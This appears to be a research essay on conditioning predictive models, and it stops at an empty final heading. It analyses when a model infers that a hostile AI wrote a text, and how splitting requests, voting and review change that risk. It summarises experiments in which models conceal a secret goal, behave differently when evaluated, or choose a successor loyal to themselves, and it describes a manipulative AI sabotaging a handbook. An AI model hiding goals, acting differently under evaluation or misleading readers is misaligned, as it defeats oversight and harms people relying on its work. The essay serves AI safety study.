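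In other cases, the Assistant's preferences showed up in text that wasn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless probability exercise and a task meant to hurt people. Both results should have been equally likely, but the model completed the message with the harmless one 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, it consistently favoured the tasks that the Assistant preferred, while its base model stayed near 50%.

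In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, which used chat models and put the examples in chat format, the Assistant's apparent earlier answers were enough to change its later ones. A chatbot that writes the handbook chapter by chapter is in a similar position, since its own finished chapters are part of the conversation. If a user instead pastes in nine chapters by someone else, those chapters are evidence about that author, and the Assistant can discuss them without changing character. The objection is therefore most convincing for a chatbot's comments on a document, less convincing for a long work of its own, and least convincing for a document it continues outside a chat.

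### Changing the breadth and nothing else

None of these experiments varies a document's breadth or consistency while keeping the quality of its parts fixed, though an experiment that did so could be fairly simple.

One hundred passages of about the same length, one from each of ten specialists in each of ten fields, can be arranged in a grid with one row per field. Each row is then a narrow document, with ten passages on one subject, and each column is a broad one, with one passage on every subject. The two sets of documents contain the same passages, so neither set can be better written than the other. Shuffling the passages within each row produces more broad documents.

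The title page would credit the document either to one invented author or to ten contributors. Breadth should raise a model's estimate of the odds that an AI wrote the document much more when the title page names one author. Comparing the two versions would show whether the model is reacting only to abrupt changes of subject, because breadth should then raise the estimate under both title pages.

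The passages would have to come from little-known authors and from before language models could write well. They should also be unpublished, so that a model is less likely to recognise them. The researchers could also date some copies 2015 and others 2026. Since no AI could have written an expert handbook in 2015, the effect of breadth should be much smaller with the earlier date. It might not vanish, because the date on a title page can be false.

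Researchers would need separate versions of the documents to test consistency. One human editor could put all 100 passages into the same voice, and the researchers could compare the edited documents with the originals. The editor shouldn't use an AI, since models are good at noticing AI prose. To vary factual consistency, the researchers could change a figure in one chapter so that it conflicts with another chapter. The new figure should give someone who reads only the changed chapter no reason to doubt it.

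A verdict of "human" or "AI" would be too crude. A model that almost never mistakes human prose for an AI's would probably answer "human" every time. Breadth might still greatly raise the probability it gives to an AI author, say from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, without changing its verdict, so the researchers should record the model's probability for each possible answer after every chapter. This would also show how quickly the evidence accumulates, and whether it accumulates faster when the fields are unrelated.

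To find out whether the inferred author affects what comes next, they would need a measurement that involves no question. They could prepare two versions of an eleventh chapter on a new subject, one by a human specialist and one by an AI, which other specialists had judged equally good. For each document they would calculate

D = log P(AI's chapter | document) − log P(human's chapter | document)

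If D is higher after broad documents than after narrow ones, and the gap is larger when the title page lists a single author, then breadth has made the model predict an AI's writing. The eleventh chapter's subject may be harder to predict after a narrow document, but that affects both versions and should largely cancel out.

The researchers should run all of these tests on a base model and on the chat model built from it, with and without chat formatting. If breadth changed D in the base model but not in the chat model, post-training would be the likely reason. If breadth changed the answers about authorship but did not change D in either model, models could make the inference but would not use it when writing. If only the single voice had an effect, models would be inferring authorship from style, and a broad handbook with ten distinct voices would pass as human even if its author were implausible.

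## From an AI author to a misaligned one

A reader who learns that an AI wrote the handbook has no particular reason to worry. The worry is about a misaligned author, meaning an AI whose aims conflict with the reader's and whose text may serve those aims. The probability of such an author is a product of two factors:

P(misaligned AI | text) = P(AI | text) × P(misaligned | AI, text)

A book's breadth can make it nearly certain that an AI wrote it. But if only one AI author in a thousand were misaligned, the probability that a misaligned AI wrote the book would be at most 0.1%.

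### How much of the web AIs write

The prior odds that an AI wrote a text depend partly on how much AIs write. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that 24% of the pages in its August 2026 crawl contained text that an AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. These estimates allow for detectors that miss AI text or mistake human text for AI text.

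*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, put the figure at only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The study used the same archive and one of the same detectors but didn't correct for the detector's errors, which may explain part of the gap. The difference in languages covered can't explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is more common in English than in other languages.

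AI writing is much more common on new pages than on old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though the Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AIs wrote or helped to write 35% of the websites newly published by mid-2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite found that the share of new English-language articles that are mainly AI-generated has stayed at about half since early 2025. At the low end, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) counted only sites that consist mostly of AI text. These made up 4.3% of a random sample, and 10% of the sites that the archive first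 visited in 2024 or 2025.

None of these averages is the right prior for a reference book by specialists. In the 2026 samples that Bestvater and colleagues examined, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI authorship, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages did. In the simplest version of the handbook calculation, each expert chapter multiplies the odds of an AI over a single human by 10. With a prior of 24%, one expert chapter makes an AI about three times as likely as a single human, but with a prior of 1%, it takes two chapters to make the two equally likely.

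### AI authors with a record

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023, machines had surpassed humans at chess but had no comparable record in research. If a predictor had attributed a brilliant new proof to an AI, that AI would have been a kind of machine nobody had seen. By late 2026 there were many examples of research by AIs, including most of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers and the Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups.

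Outstanding work is therefore much more likely to come from an AI than it was in 2023, and that AI is now probably an ordinary commercial model doing what a customer asked. In 2023, someone could argue that a certain document must have come from something strange and perhaps hostile, because no known machine or group of humans could have produced it. That argument now fails for a growing range of documents, because known models can produce them.

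Many documents also have both human and AI authors. People contributed much to the Lean version of the classification. Axios points out that people use AIs to outline, draft, rewrite and edit. Graphite counts an article as mainly AI-generated if detectors classify most of its text as AI-written or AI-assisted, so its figure of about half includes some articles whose ideas came from a person.

When a person and an AI produce a text together, the aims behind it may be the person's. Suppose an insurance company has an AI write the handbook's chapter on marine insurance and tells it to play down shipowners' rights. The chapter would mislead shipowners because the AI followed instructions. A reader would have good reason to distrust the chapter without supposing that the AI had a plan of its own.

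### Imitating an AI that nobody has built

The argument for danger begins with a request that humans probably can't fulfil, such as asking a predictor for a full solution to the alignment problem dated one year from now. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the predictor may predict that the most likely source is a deceptive AI that published a false solution to manipulate whoever was using the predictor. The output would then be a prediction of what such an AI would write.

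The training data doesn't need to contain any text by such an AI. A good predictor should give some probability to powerful, hostile AIs existing now or in the future, and a document that humans were unlikely to write raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictors to imitate hostile superintelligences before anyone builds one.

A model can draw on fiction to fill in the character of a hostile AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned how to keep the goal hidden. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. But the supplied words had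 already established that the character had a secret goal, so the example doesn't show that a model would infer one from work that was merely too good to be human.

Hubinger and colleagues think imitating a misaligned AI would be dangerous even if the predictor were far from superintelligent. They compare such a predictor to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and hundreds of such researchers could threaten humanity's survival. Sabotaging the handbook would take no more than a specialist's knowledge. A predictor that can work out how thick a bridge cable should be can also recommend one that is slightly too thin.

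Still, a predictor with limited ability may imitate a brilliant manipulator clumsily, making mistakes that a competent engineer could catch. For most of their analysis, Hubinger and colleagues assume that reading such an imitation is always fatal. That is a cautious assumption for planning, but it is much stronger than the comparison with the researcher supports.

They also note that asking a predictor what people will write in the future is fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist by then, but dangerous if they are likely to. The method would therefore work only in a world that was already going to be safe, unless users could steer the predictor away from misaligned authors.

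One way to do that is to train the predictor only on old text. A collection that stopped before 2022 would contain almost no AI writing, but it would also leave out everything people have learned since. Another is to remove AI text from newer data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI. Some AI text would get through, because it appears on perhaps a quarter of pages and detectors make mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues warn that any that did would undermine what the model is meant to learn. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a hostile AI could persuade humans to write what it wanted.

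### An AI that can meet any condition

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) give a simple formula for how quickly an unlikely request makes a hostile AI the best explanation. They imagine a manipulative AI that has secretly taken control of the world the predictor is describing. It knows that people use predictors, and it wants to influence them through the text they read. They assume that, with a probability of about 1, the AI can anticipate whatever condition those people will set and arrange events to meet it.

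Call x the probability that the condition would come about naturally, without such an AI. Then

odds of manipulation after conditioning = odds before × 1/x

If the odds of a manipulative AI start at 1 to 1 million, a condition with a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 raises them to 1 to 1,000, and one with a natural probability of 1 in 1 million makes them even. This assumes that a manipulative AI is certain to meet the condition. Hubinger and colleagues assumed the same in their 2023 paper, though they noted in passing that if the AI's chance of meeting the condition is lower, users can safely set less likely conditions.

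Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the 2023 paper, made this point in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. If the AI has to guess the condition and succeeds with probability p, the odds are multiplied by only p/x, so they fall when p is smaller than x. Jermyn suggested that users draw up ten equally good plans and choose one at random. The AI could then only guess which plan they had chosen, so p would be at most 0.1.

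Lucassen doubted this would help and replied with a small example in which four events would be equally useful and only one of them can happen.

| What the user conditions on | Natural probability | Probability with a manipulative AI | Change in the odds of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed event | 1/4 | 1 | × 4 |
| One of four events, chosen at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | none |
| One of four rarer events, chosen at random | 1/8 | 1/4 | × 2 |
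| "One of the four rarer events happens" | 1/2 | 1 | × 2 |

In the second row, the four events cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway. Randomising seems to remove the risk there, but the user could have had the same benefit without setting any condition. In the third row, the events are rarer and together cover only half of the possibilities. Choosing among them at random doubles the odds of manipulation, as does asking for any one of the four in the last row. On Lucassen's account, randomising is a roundabout way of setting a weaker condition.

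Jermyn accepted this and concluded that users should set the least specific condition that achieves their goal. In the last reply, Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising, since it might still help in more complicated cases.

The toy example leaves out two such cases. In the first, the AI has to guess the list of four events as well, so p is lower than 1/4 and randomising brings a real gain. In the second, the events don't exclude one another. If all ten of Jermyn's plans could be true together, a sufficiently powerful AI could arrange all ten, which would bring p back to 1.

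For a book, the size of p depends on when the AI learns about the request. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten subjects from a list of 1,000, so an AI that wrote its handbook in advance would almost certainly choose the wrong ones. A human publisher who had to guess would be just as unlikely to choose the right ones, so the two probabilities cancel in the ratio. An AI that a customer asks for these ten subjects doesn't have to guess, so it is plausible to assume that p is 1 for an assistant answering a prompt. But that assistant may be benign, and it can receive the request without controlling the world. The assumption is much harder to justify for a hidden AI that has to predict, perhaps years ahead, what somebody will ask a predictor.

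### Benign AI authors

Lucassen and Hubinger left open whether friendly AIs might also try to influence predictors, and whether that would help. If friendly AIs did try, an unlikely condition would raise the probability of a friendly AI as well as a hostile one. The balance between them would depend on how common each kind was to begin with.

Hubinger and colleagues considered having a user condition on news that every major AI company had adopted a particular safe method, or had tested its systems much more thoroughly than companies do now. If the predictor still attributed the text to an AI, that AI would be more likely to be aligned. But the user would need a good idea of which methods work. If the news reported success with a method that the predictor expected to fail, the predictor might infer that the reporters were mistaken or that somebody was manipulating them. Hubinger and colleagues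 thought nobody knew well enough in 2023 which methods work, and recommended this approach only as a backstop.

Since then, AIs have filled much of the web with text that gives some impression of what an AI author is usually like. Visokay and colleagues trace nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text to the least connected sites, which belong mainly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted sites scored about twice as positive in sentiment as other sites and were more similar to one another in meaning. The rate of false statements was not significantly higher in months with more AI text.

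This is mild evidence that most AI authors are benign, but it does little to rule out rare exceptions. One manipulative document in a million would have no visible effect on monthly averages, and a careful manipulator could mislead readers without stating anything false.

### What models learn from text about AIs

A predictor's continuation depends on how it predicts AIs will behave, which may differ from how real ones do. If its training data about AIs were mostly stories in which they betray people, it might give its AI authors the same habits. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a small, 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first version was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained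 on unfiltered text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in the third version's data and well in the fourth's.

Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. Some scenarios resembled those in the invented documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had not used for the documents.

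| Training text | Misaligned choices, similar situations | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the rise from 45% to 51% might partly reflect the model becoming less sure of the answer. Misaligned choices also did not rise on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI did help, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models expect somewhat worse conduct from an AI.

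Further training to make the models helpful and safe reduced these differences but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, after this further training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues tested only small models on two-option questions, and did not repeat the runs because pre-training was too expensive.

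Descriptions can also change specific habits. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents saying that it adds type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that somebody was evaluating it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can be fragile. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of principles. Then they gave it 8,192 examples of dispatchers making choices that both fitted the charter and earned the most profit. In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

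They repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with choices that put profit ahead of the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Bayes' theorem supports roughly this large a reversal. The other 8,028 examples are not evidence of the dispatcher's motive, because a charter-follower and a profit-seeker would make the same choices in them. Only the 164 distinguish between the two, and all of them are evidence of profit-seeking, so a general reputation for principle shouldn't count for much against them.

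### Bad code and bad characters

Betley and colleagues (2025) gave the name "emergent misalignment" to the way models trained on insecure code can misbehave in unrelated conversations. The persona selection view explains this behavior as an inference from bad code to a bad character.

The effect is less general than early reports suggested. Betley and colleagues' best-known rate, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions they had chosen for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and repeated both with a second random seed. Then they compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences.

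To complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became reliably more misaligned when trained on insecure code than on secure code. Three more did so with one seed but not the other.

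The timing is harder to reconcile with a simple inference about character. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, and in five of the seven affected runs the researchers could have stopped training early and kept at least 90% of the skill with none of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long. An inference is still possible, since evidence about a character might accumulate for some time before it changes the model's behaviour. But their result shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile in general.

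There is more direct evidence that characters are involved. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger in misaligned versions of the model and also appeared when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

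A document in a prompt doesn't retrain the model, so the closest parallel to the handbook is an experiment, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, in which Afonin and colleagues (2025) only put examples of bad work in the prompt. Bad medical and security examples produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2% to 17% of the time, but insecure code produced none. A handbook that gave dangerous advice about heart surgery might therefore make a model's later chapters worse in other ways. In all these experiments, the trigger was harmful work. Secure code, which takes at least as much skill to write, had much less effect.

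### What breadth says about aims

Expert chapters on ten subjects resemble the ambiguous examples in the ship experiment. An honest AI and a hostile one could both write them, so they are little evidence of which one did. They still raise the probability of a misaligned author, up to a limit, because they make it more likely that the author is an AI of any kind.

Suppose that, before anyone reads the handbook, its author has a 90% chance of being human, a 9.99% chance of being an ordinary AI and a 0.01% chance of being a misaligned one. Suppose also that the misaligned AI could write the handbook. The probability that it did depends heavily on whether ordinary AIs could have written it too.

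| How much likelier the book is from a capable AI than from humans | Misaligned author, if ordinary AIs can write it | Misaligned author, if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.1% | 53% |

*Probability of a misaligned author after reading, on invented numbers.*

If ordinary AIs can write the book, the probability of a misaligned author can never exceed about 0.1%, the share of misaligned AIs among all AI authors. More breadth only makes it more certain that some AI wrote it. If ordinary AIs can't write the book, that limit doesn't apply, and strong enough evidence against human authors makes a misaligned AI the best remaining explanation. Hubinger and colleagues had roughly this second situation in mind in 2023. It would arise again if someone asked a predictor for work far beyond the abilities of any AI it had information about.

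The limit would be higher if a misaligned AI were more likely than an ordinary one to write this kind of book. For example, a hidden AI that wanted readers' trust might take unusual care over a reference work. If a misaligned AI were ten times as likely as an ordinary one to write the book, the 0.09% in the table would become 0.9%. The book's consistency is little evidence either way, because a liar has to be consistent and an honest author who checks the facts usually will be too.

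The direction of a book's errors is much better evidence about its author's aims than the book's breadth, which is poor evidence that anyone planted an error. If the mistakes in a chapter on marine insurance all favour insurers, somebody probably wanted them there, though that could be the AI or the person who commissioned the book. Finding such a pattern takes a specialist, and a book on ten subjects needs ten of them, so breadth makes planted errors harder to find.

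## What splitting a request gains

An editor who wants the ten chapters of the handbook can ask a model for each one separately, such as a chapter on heart surgery and then a chapter on volcanology. This is parallel splitting, which means asking for the pieces in separate runs, none of which contains another's output. The editor chooses the pieces, writes a prompt for each that doesn't mention the others, runs the model on each prompt, and collects the results.

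Parallel splitting works because a language model carries nothing over from one run to the next. Its internal numbers stay fixed after training, so its output depends only on its context window, which holds the prompt and whatever the model has generated so far in that run. In the volcanology run, an ideal predictor's log odds of an AI author are therefore

log prior odds + log [ P(volcanology chapter | AI) / P(volcanology chapter | human) ]

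with one term for one chapter. A single run for the whole book adds up ten such terms. On the simplest numbers for the handbook, where each expert chapter multiplies the odds by 10, the single run ends at 10 million to 1 in favour of an AI. Each separate run ends at 1 to 100.

A human is a sensible guess about the author of each chapter, and no run contains a request for all ten chapters by one author, so splitting the request doesn't trick the predictor into a mistake.

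A careless prompt for one part can reveal its combination with the others. If the volcanology prompt opens with the handbook's table of contents, or mentions that the same author has already covered heart surgery and organ building, it contains most of the evidence that splitting was meant to remove. Notes that a chatbot stores about a user between conversations could cause the same problem.

Some software already works this way for other reasons. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Claude Code can hand a task to a subagent, a separate instance of the model with its own context window that returns only its result. This is meant to keep clutter out of the main session, which still collects all the results.

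Hubinger and colleagues proposed a time limit that has each run predict only the near future, and they paired it with parallel splitting. Many short runs on different parts of a problem could recover some of the research lost because of the limit.

### One run or two

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* contains a small model of when splitting pays. A plan has two steps with natural probabilities x₁ and x₂, meaning their chances of coming about without a manipulative AI behind them. Before the user sets any condition, the odds that such an AI lies behind a run are r. The model assumes, as before, that a manipulative AI can meet any condition. If the steps are independent, a single run that asks for both is natural with probability

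x₁x₂ / (x₁x₂ + r)

If the user asks for the steps in separate, independent runs, the probability that both runs are natural is

x₁/(x₁ + r) × x₂/(x₂ + r) = x₁x₂ / ((x₁ + r)(x₂ + r))

The numerators are the same, so the better strategy is the one with the smaller denominator. Splitting wins when

(x₁ + r)(x₂ + r) < x₁x₂ + r

Multiplying out the left side, subtracting x₁x₂ from both sides and dividing by r leaves

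x₁ + x₂ + r < 1

When r is very small, the risk in the single run is about r/(x₁x₂). The total risk in the two separate runs is about r/x₁ + r/x₂, which is x₁ + x₂ times the risk in the single run. Splitting the request exposes the user to the prior risk twice, but the improbability of one step no longer raises the risk in the other step's run.

The post's example has an easy step with a natural probability of 0.9 and a hard one of 0.1. If the model gives a natural world a prior probability of 0.99, r is about 0.0101. The single run is then natural with probability 89.9%, and the two separate runs are both natural with probability 89.8%. Splitting slightly lowers the probability because the sum x₁ + x₂ + r is just over 1. Almost all of the improbability is in the hard step, which is just as improbable in its own run.

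If both steps have a natural probability of 0.01, the single run is natural only about 1% of the time. Splitting raises this to about 25%, which is still low because each step alone is about as unlikely as the manipulative AI.

The gain also depends on how evenly the split divides the improbability. The plan in the post's example has an overall natural probability of 0.09. If the user could split it into two steps with natural probabilities of 0.3 each, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, both runs would be natural 93.6% of the time.

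Lucassen and Hubinger also consider carrying out part of the plan in the real world. In their example, a user who does the easy step and asks the model for the hard one succeeds 81.7% of the time, and one who does the hard step and asks for the easy one succeeds 9.9% of the time. Both do worse than a user who asks for everything at once. They call this result strange. It depends on the assumption that the user is no more likely to complete a step than the people in the predicted world. That assumption can fail when the user has relevant expertise, so an editor who is also a contract lawyer should write the chapter on contract law.

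### Steps that come together

The formulas assume that one step's success doesn't affect the other's chances, and the post notes that dependence can make the single run better or worse. Let y be the natural probability of step two given that step one has happened. The single run is then natural with probability x₁y/(x₁y + r), and splitting wins only when

y < x₂ / (x₁ + x₂ + r)

When the two steps are equally likely and r is very small, the right-hand side is close to one half. The user should then split only if the second step has less than an even chance after the first.

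With two steps of probability 0.01 again and r at 0.0101, splitting gives a natural result with probability 25% if the steps are independent, compared with 1% for a single run. But if anyone who has managed the first step will manage the second 90% of the time, the single run is natural with probability 47%, nearly twice the figure for splitting. The handbook's chapters on contract law and marine insurance are probably related in this way.

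### How finely to cut

The gain grows quickly with the number of steps. For ten independent steps, each with a natural probability of 0.3, the natural probability of all ten together is about 6 in a million. With r at 0.001, a single run that covers all ten is natural only 0.6% of the time. When each step has its own run, all ten runs are natural about 97% of the time.

Cutting more finely eventually does harm. Suppose the same improbability could be spread evenly over any number of pieces.

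| Number of runs | Natural probability of each piece | Chance that every run is natural |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000006 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 94.6% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 96.7% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 96.4% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 89.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 36% |

*The ten-step plan divided into equal, independent pieces, with r = 0.001.*

The first split lowers the total risk more than all later splits combined, and beyond about a dozen runs the total risk rises. If X is the natural probability of the whole and r, the prior risk in each run, is small, then k equal pieces have a total risk of about k × r × X^(−1/k). This is smallest when k is the natural logarithm of 1/X, which is 12 here. Each piece then has a natural probability of about 0.37, so the ideal piece is somewhat unlikely. Splitting until every piece is nearly certain raises the total risk above this minimum, because each run adds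 at least r however ordinary its request.

Real requests don't divide this evenly. A chapter on bridge design, for example, has no natural point that splits its improbability in half. But judging by the table, an editor doesn't need to find the exact optimum, because any number of runs from five to twenty gives nearly the same result.

### Small risks that add up

When the pieces carry different risks, p₁ for the first run, p₂ for the second and so on, the chance that at least one of N independent runs goes wrong is

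1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this formula for the chance that a model misbehaves at least once across many requests. It finds that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to cause misbehavior. The same would hold for the pieces of a book. If nine chapters each carry a risk of 0.1% and the tenth carries 10%, the total risk is 10.8%, and eliminating the risk in the nine would only lower it to 10%.

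Hubinger and colleagues point out that if every run has the same risk p of meeting a deceptive author, a user can make only about 1/p runs before expecting to meet one. With a risk of 1%, that is 100 runs. The chance of at least one bad run in those 100 is 63%, because one is an average, and some sets of 100 contain two or three while others contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The paper also reports that models which answered a request acceptably on one try often gave a harmful answer somewhere in 10,000 tries. A few good chapters are therefore weak evidence about p. Even with a risk of 10% per run, ten runs in a row would all be clean 35% of the time.

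Even so, the limit on the number of runs can be high. Hubinger and colleagues describe a floor on how unlikely a request can safely be, set by the predictor's probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Say that probability is one in a million, and each step of a plan has a natural probability of 0.1. A single run that asks for six steps is at the floor, where a hostile author is as likely as a natural one. In a run that asks for one step, the risk of a hostile author is about 1 in 100,000, so a user could make about 100,000 such runs before expecting one bad text.

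### When the runs share one risk

The 1/p estimate requires the runs to be independent, which depends on whether p describes the user's uncertainty or the predictor's. Suppose a user thinks each of 100 runs has a 1% chance of a manipulative author. In the real world a hidden AI either exists or doesn't, but the predictor may assign some probability to each case. If so, it samples separately in each run, writing some texts as if from a world with such an AI and others as if from a world without one, in proportion to those probabilities. The 1% risks then accumulate to a 63% chance of at least one manipulative author.

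Alternatively, the predictor may have inferred from its training data whether such an AI exists, and the 1% may be the user's uncertainty about its conclusion. In that case, either all the runs have a manipulative author or none do, so the chance of encountering one stays at 1% however many runs there are. Hubinger and colleagues call this logical correlation, because the user is uncertain about the result of a calculation that the predictor has in effect already done.

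Most cases would fall somewhere in between. A user might think there is a 90% chance that the predictor's risk per run is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, which gives an average risk of about 1.1% per run. The chance of at least one manipulated text in 100 runs is then 19%, compared with 67% if the runs were independent at the average risk. It is lower because most of the danger comes from the possibility that the predictor is the riskier kind, and whether it is doesn't change from run to run.

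Lucassen and Hubinger expect a capable model to be much less uncertain about the world than its users, so the runs would look strongly correlated to them. They think a manipulative AI could weaken this correlation by hiding its presence on the internet. Hiding wouldn't change the predictor's average probability that the AI exists, but it would keep the predictor from becoming sure either way, so the risk would accumulate again. They leave open how much a predictor could find out about an AI that was trying to hide.

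Nobody seems to have measured this for inferred authors, but researchers have measured it for ordinary errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On any one question, a model's answers scattered independently around that model's own average. But that average was often far from the truth, so the errors are correlated for someone who doesn't know how far off it is. Across questions, the errors in two answers by the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906.

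With a correlation ρ, N answers are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At 0.906, thirty answers are worth 1.1, and averaging them reduced the typical model's error by just 1.7%. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make a thousand answers worth only about ten. Bad estimates aren't manipulative authors, so the figure of 0.906 can't be transferred to them. It does show how far apart the two kinds of uncertainty can be in the same set of runs.

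### Taking a vote

If some runs may go wrong, a user could repeat each one and take the majority answer, which is called ensembling. Hubinger and colleagues suggest it as a way to make a large number of runs safer. If each run has an independent 1% risk of going wrong, two or more of three runs go wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

Voting reduces only the part of the risk that is independent between runs. If the predictor treats the author as a manipulative AI, all three runs will have that author and the vote will be unanimous. Correlation therefore stops risk from accumulating over many runs, but it also stops a vote from reducing it.

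In tests on ordinary tasks, repeated runs of one model agree so often that voting barely helps. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), 28 models accepted or rejected items such as factual claims and computer programs. The median correlation between repeated runs of the same model, estimated from the votes, was 1.00, and a majority of three was barely better than one run. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports that when models stood in for individual voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

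Using different models helps more, though within limits. Li and Hai found average correlations of roughly 0.59 between openly available models from different families. In the simplest version of their theory, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ( −Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ )

where a is the accuracy of one model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For models that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.59, this comes to about 14%. An unlimited number of voters would cut the error rate only from 20% to 14%.

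Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Voting can work very well when errors are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move its own run, with a prompt containing only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and sampled answers until one led by three votes. The runs were sequential, since each passed its new position to the next, but they show that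 voting can help complete a task without errors even when it is split into a great many pieces.

With an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per move, a single attempt would probably fail within the first few thousand moves. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move, and the chance of any error in the whole task to about 0.1%, if errors are independent and there is only one rival answer. The system made no errors, and in an earlier check on 10,000 moves, two runs never went wrong on the same move. The models already had the right strategy, so their mistakes were probably slips, which vary from run to run, unlike errors caused by a false belief. Even so, one awkward move took 18 rounds of voting.

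Voting on a chapter is harder than voting on a disk, because three runs on heart surgery will give three different texts. An editor would have to compare particular recommendations, such as the dose of a drug. Voting also triples the number of texts to generate. Hubinger and colleagues warn that voting doesn't help if even one text by a malign AI is catastrophic, for example because the predicted AI would try to hack the computer that the model runs on.

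Review by a specialist is an alternative to voting, and splitting makes it easier because each chapter needs only one kind of reviewer. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which the check passes correct answers, divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If a surgeon passes 90% of sound chapters and 9% of unsound ones, the surgeon's approval multiplies the odds by ten. But this result requires the reviewer's mistakes to be independent of the author's. A manipulative author would write the kind of unsound chapter that surgeons pass, and if surgeons passed 80% of those, their approval would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

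### Splitting the handbook

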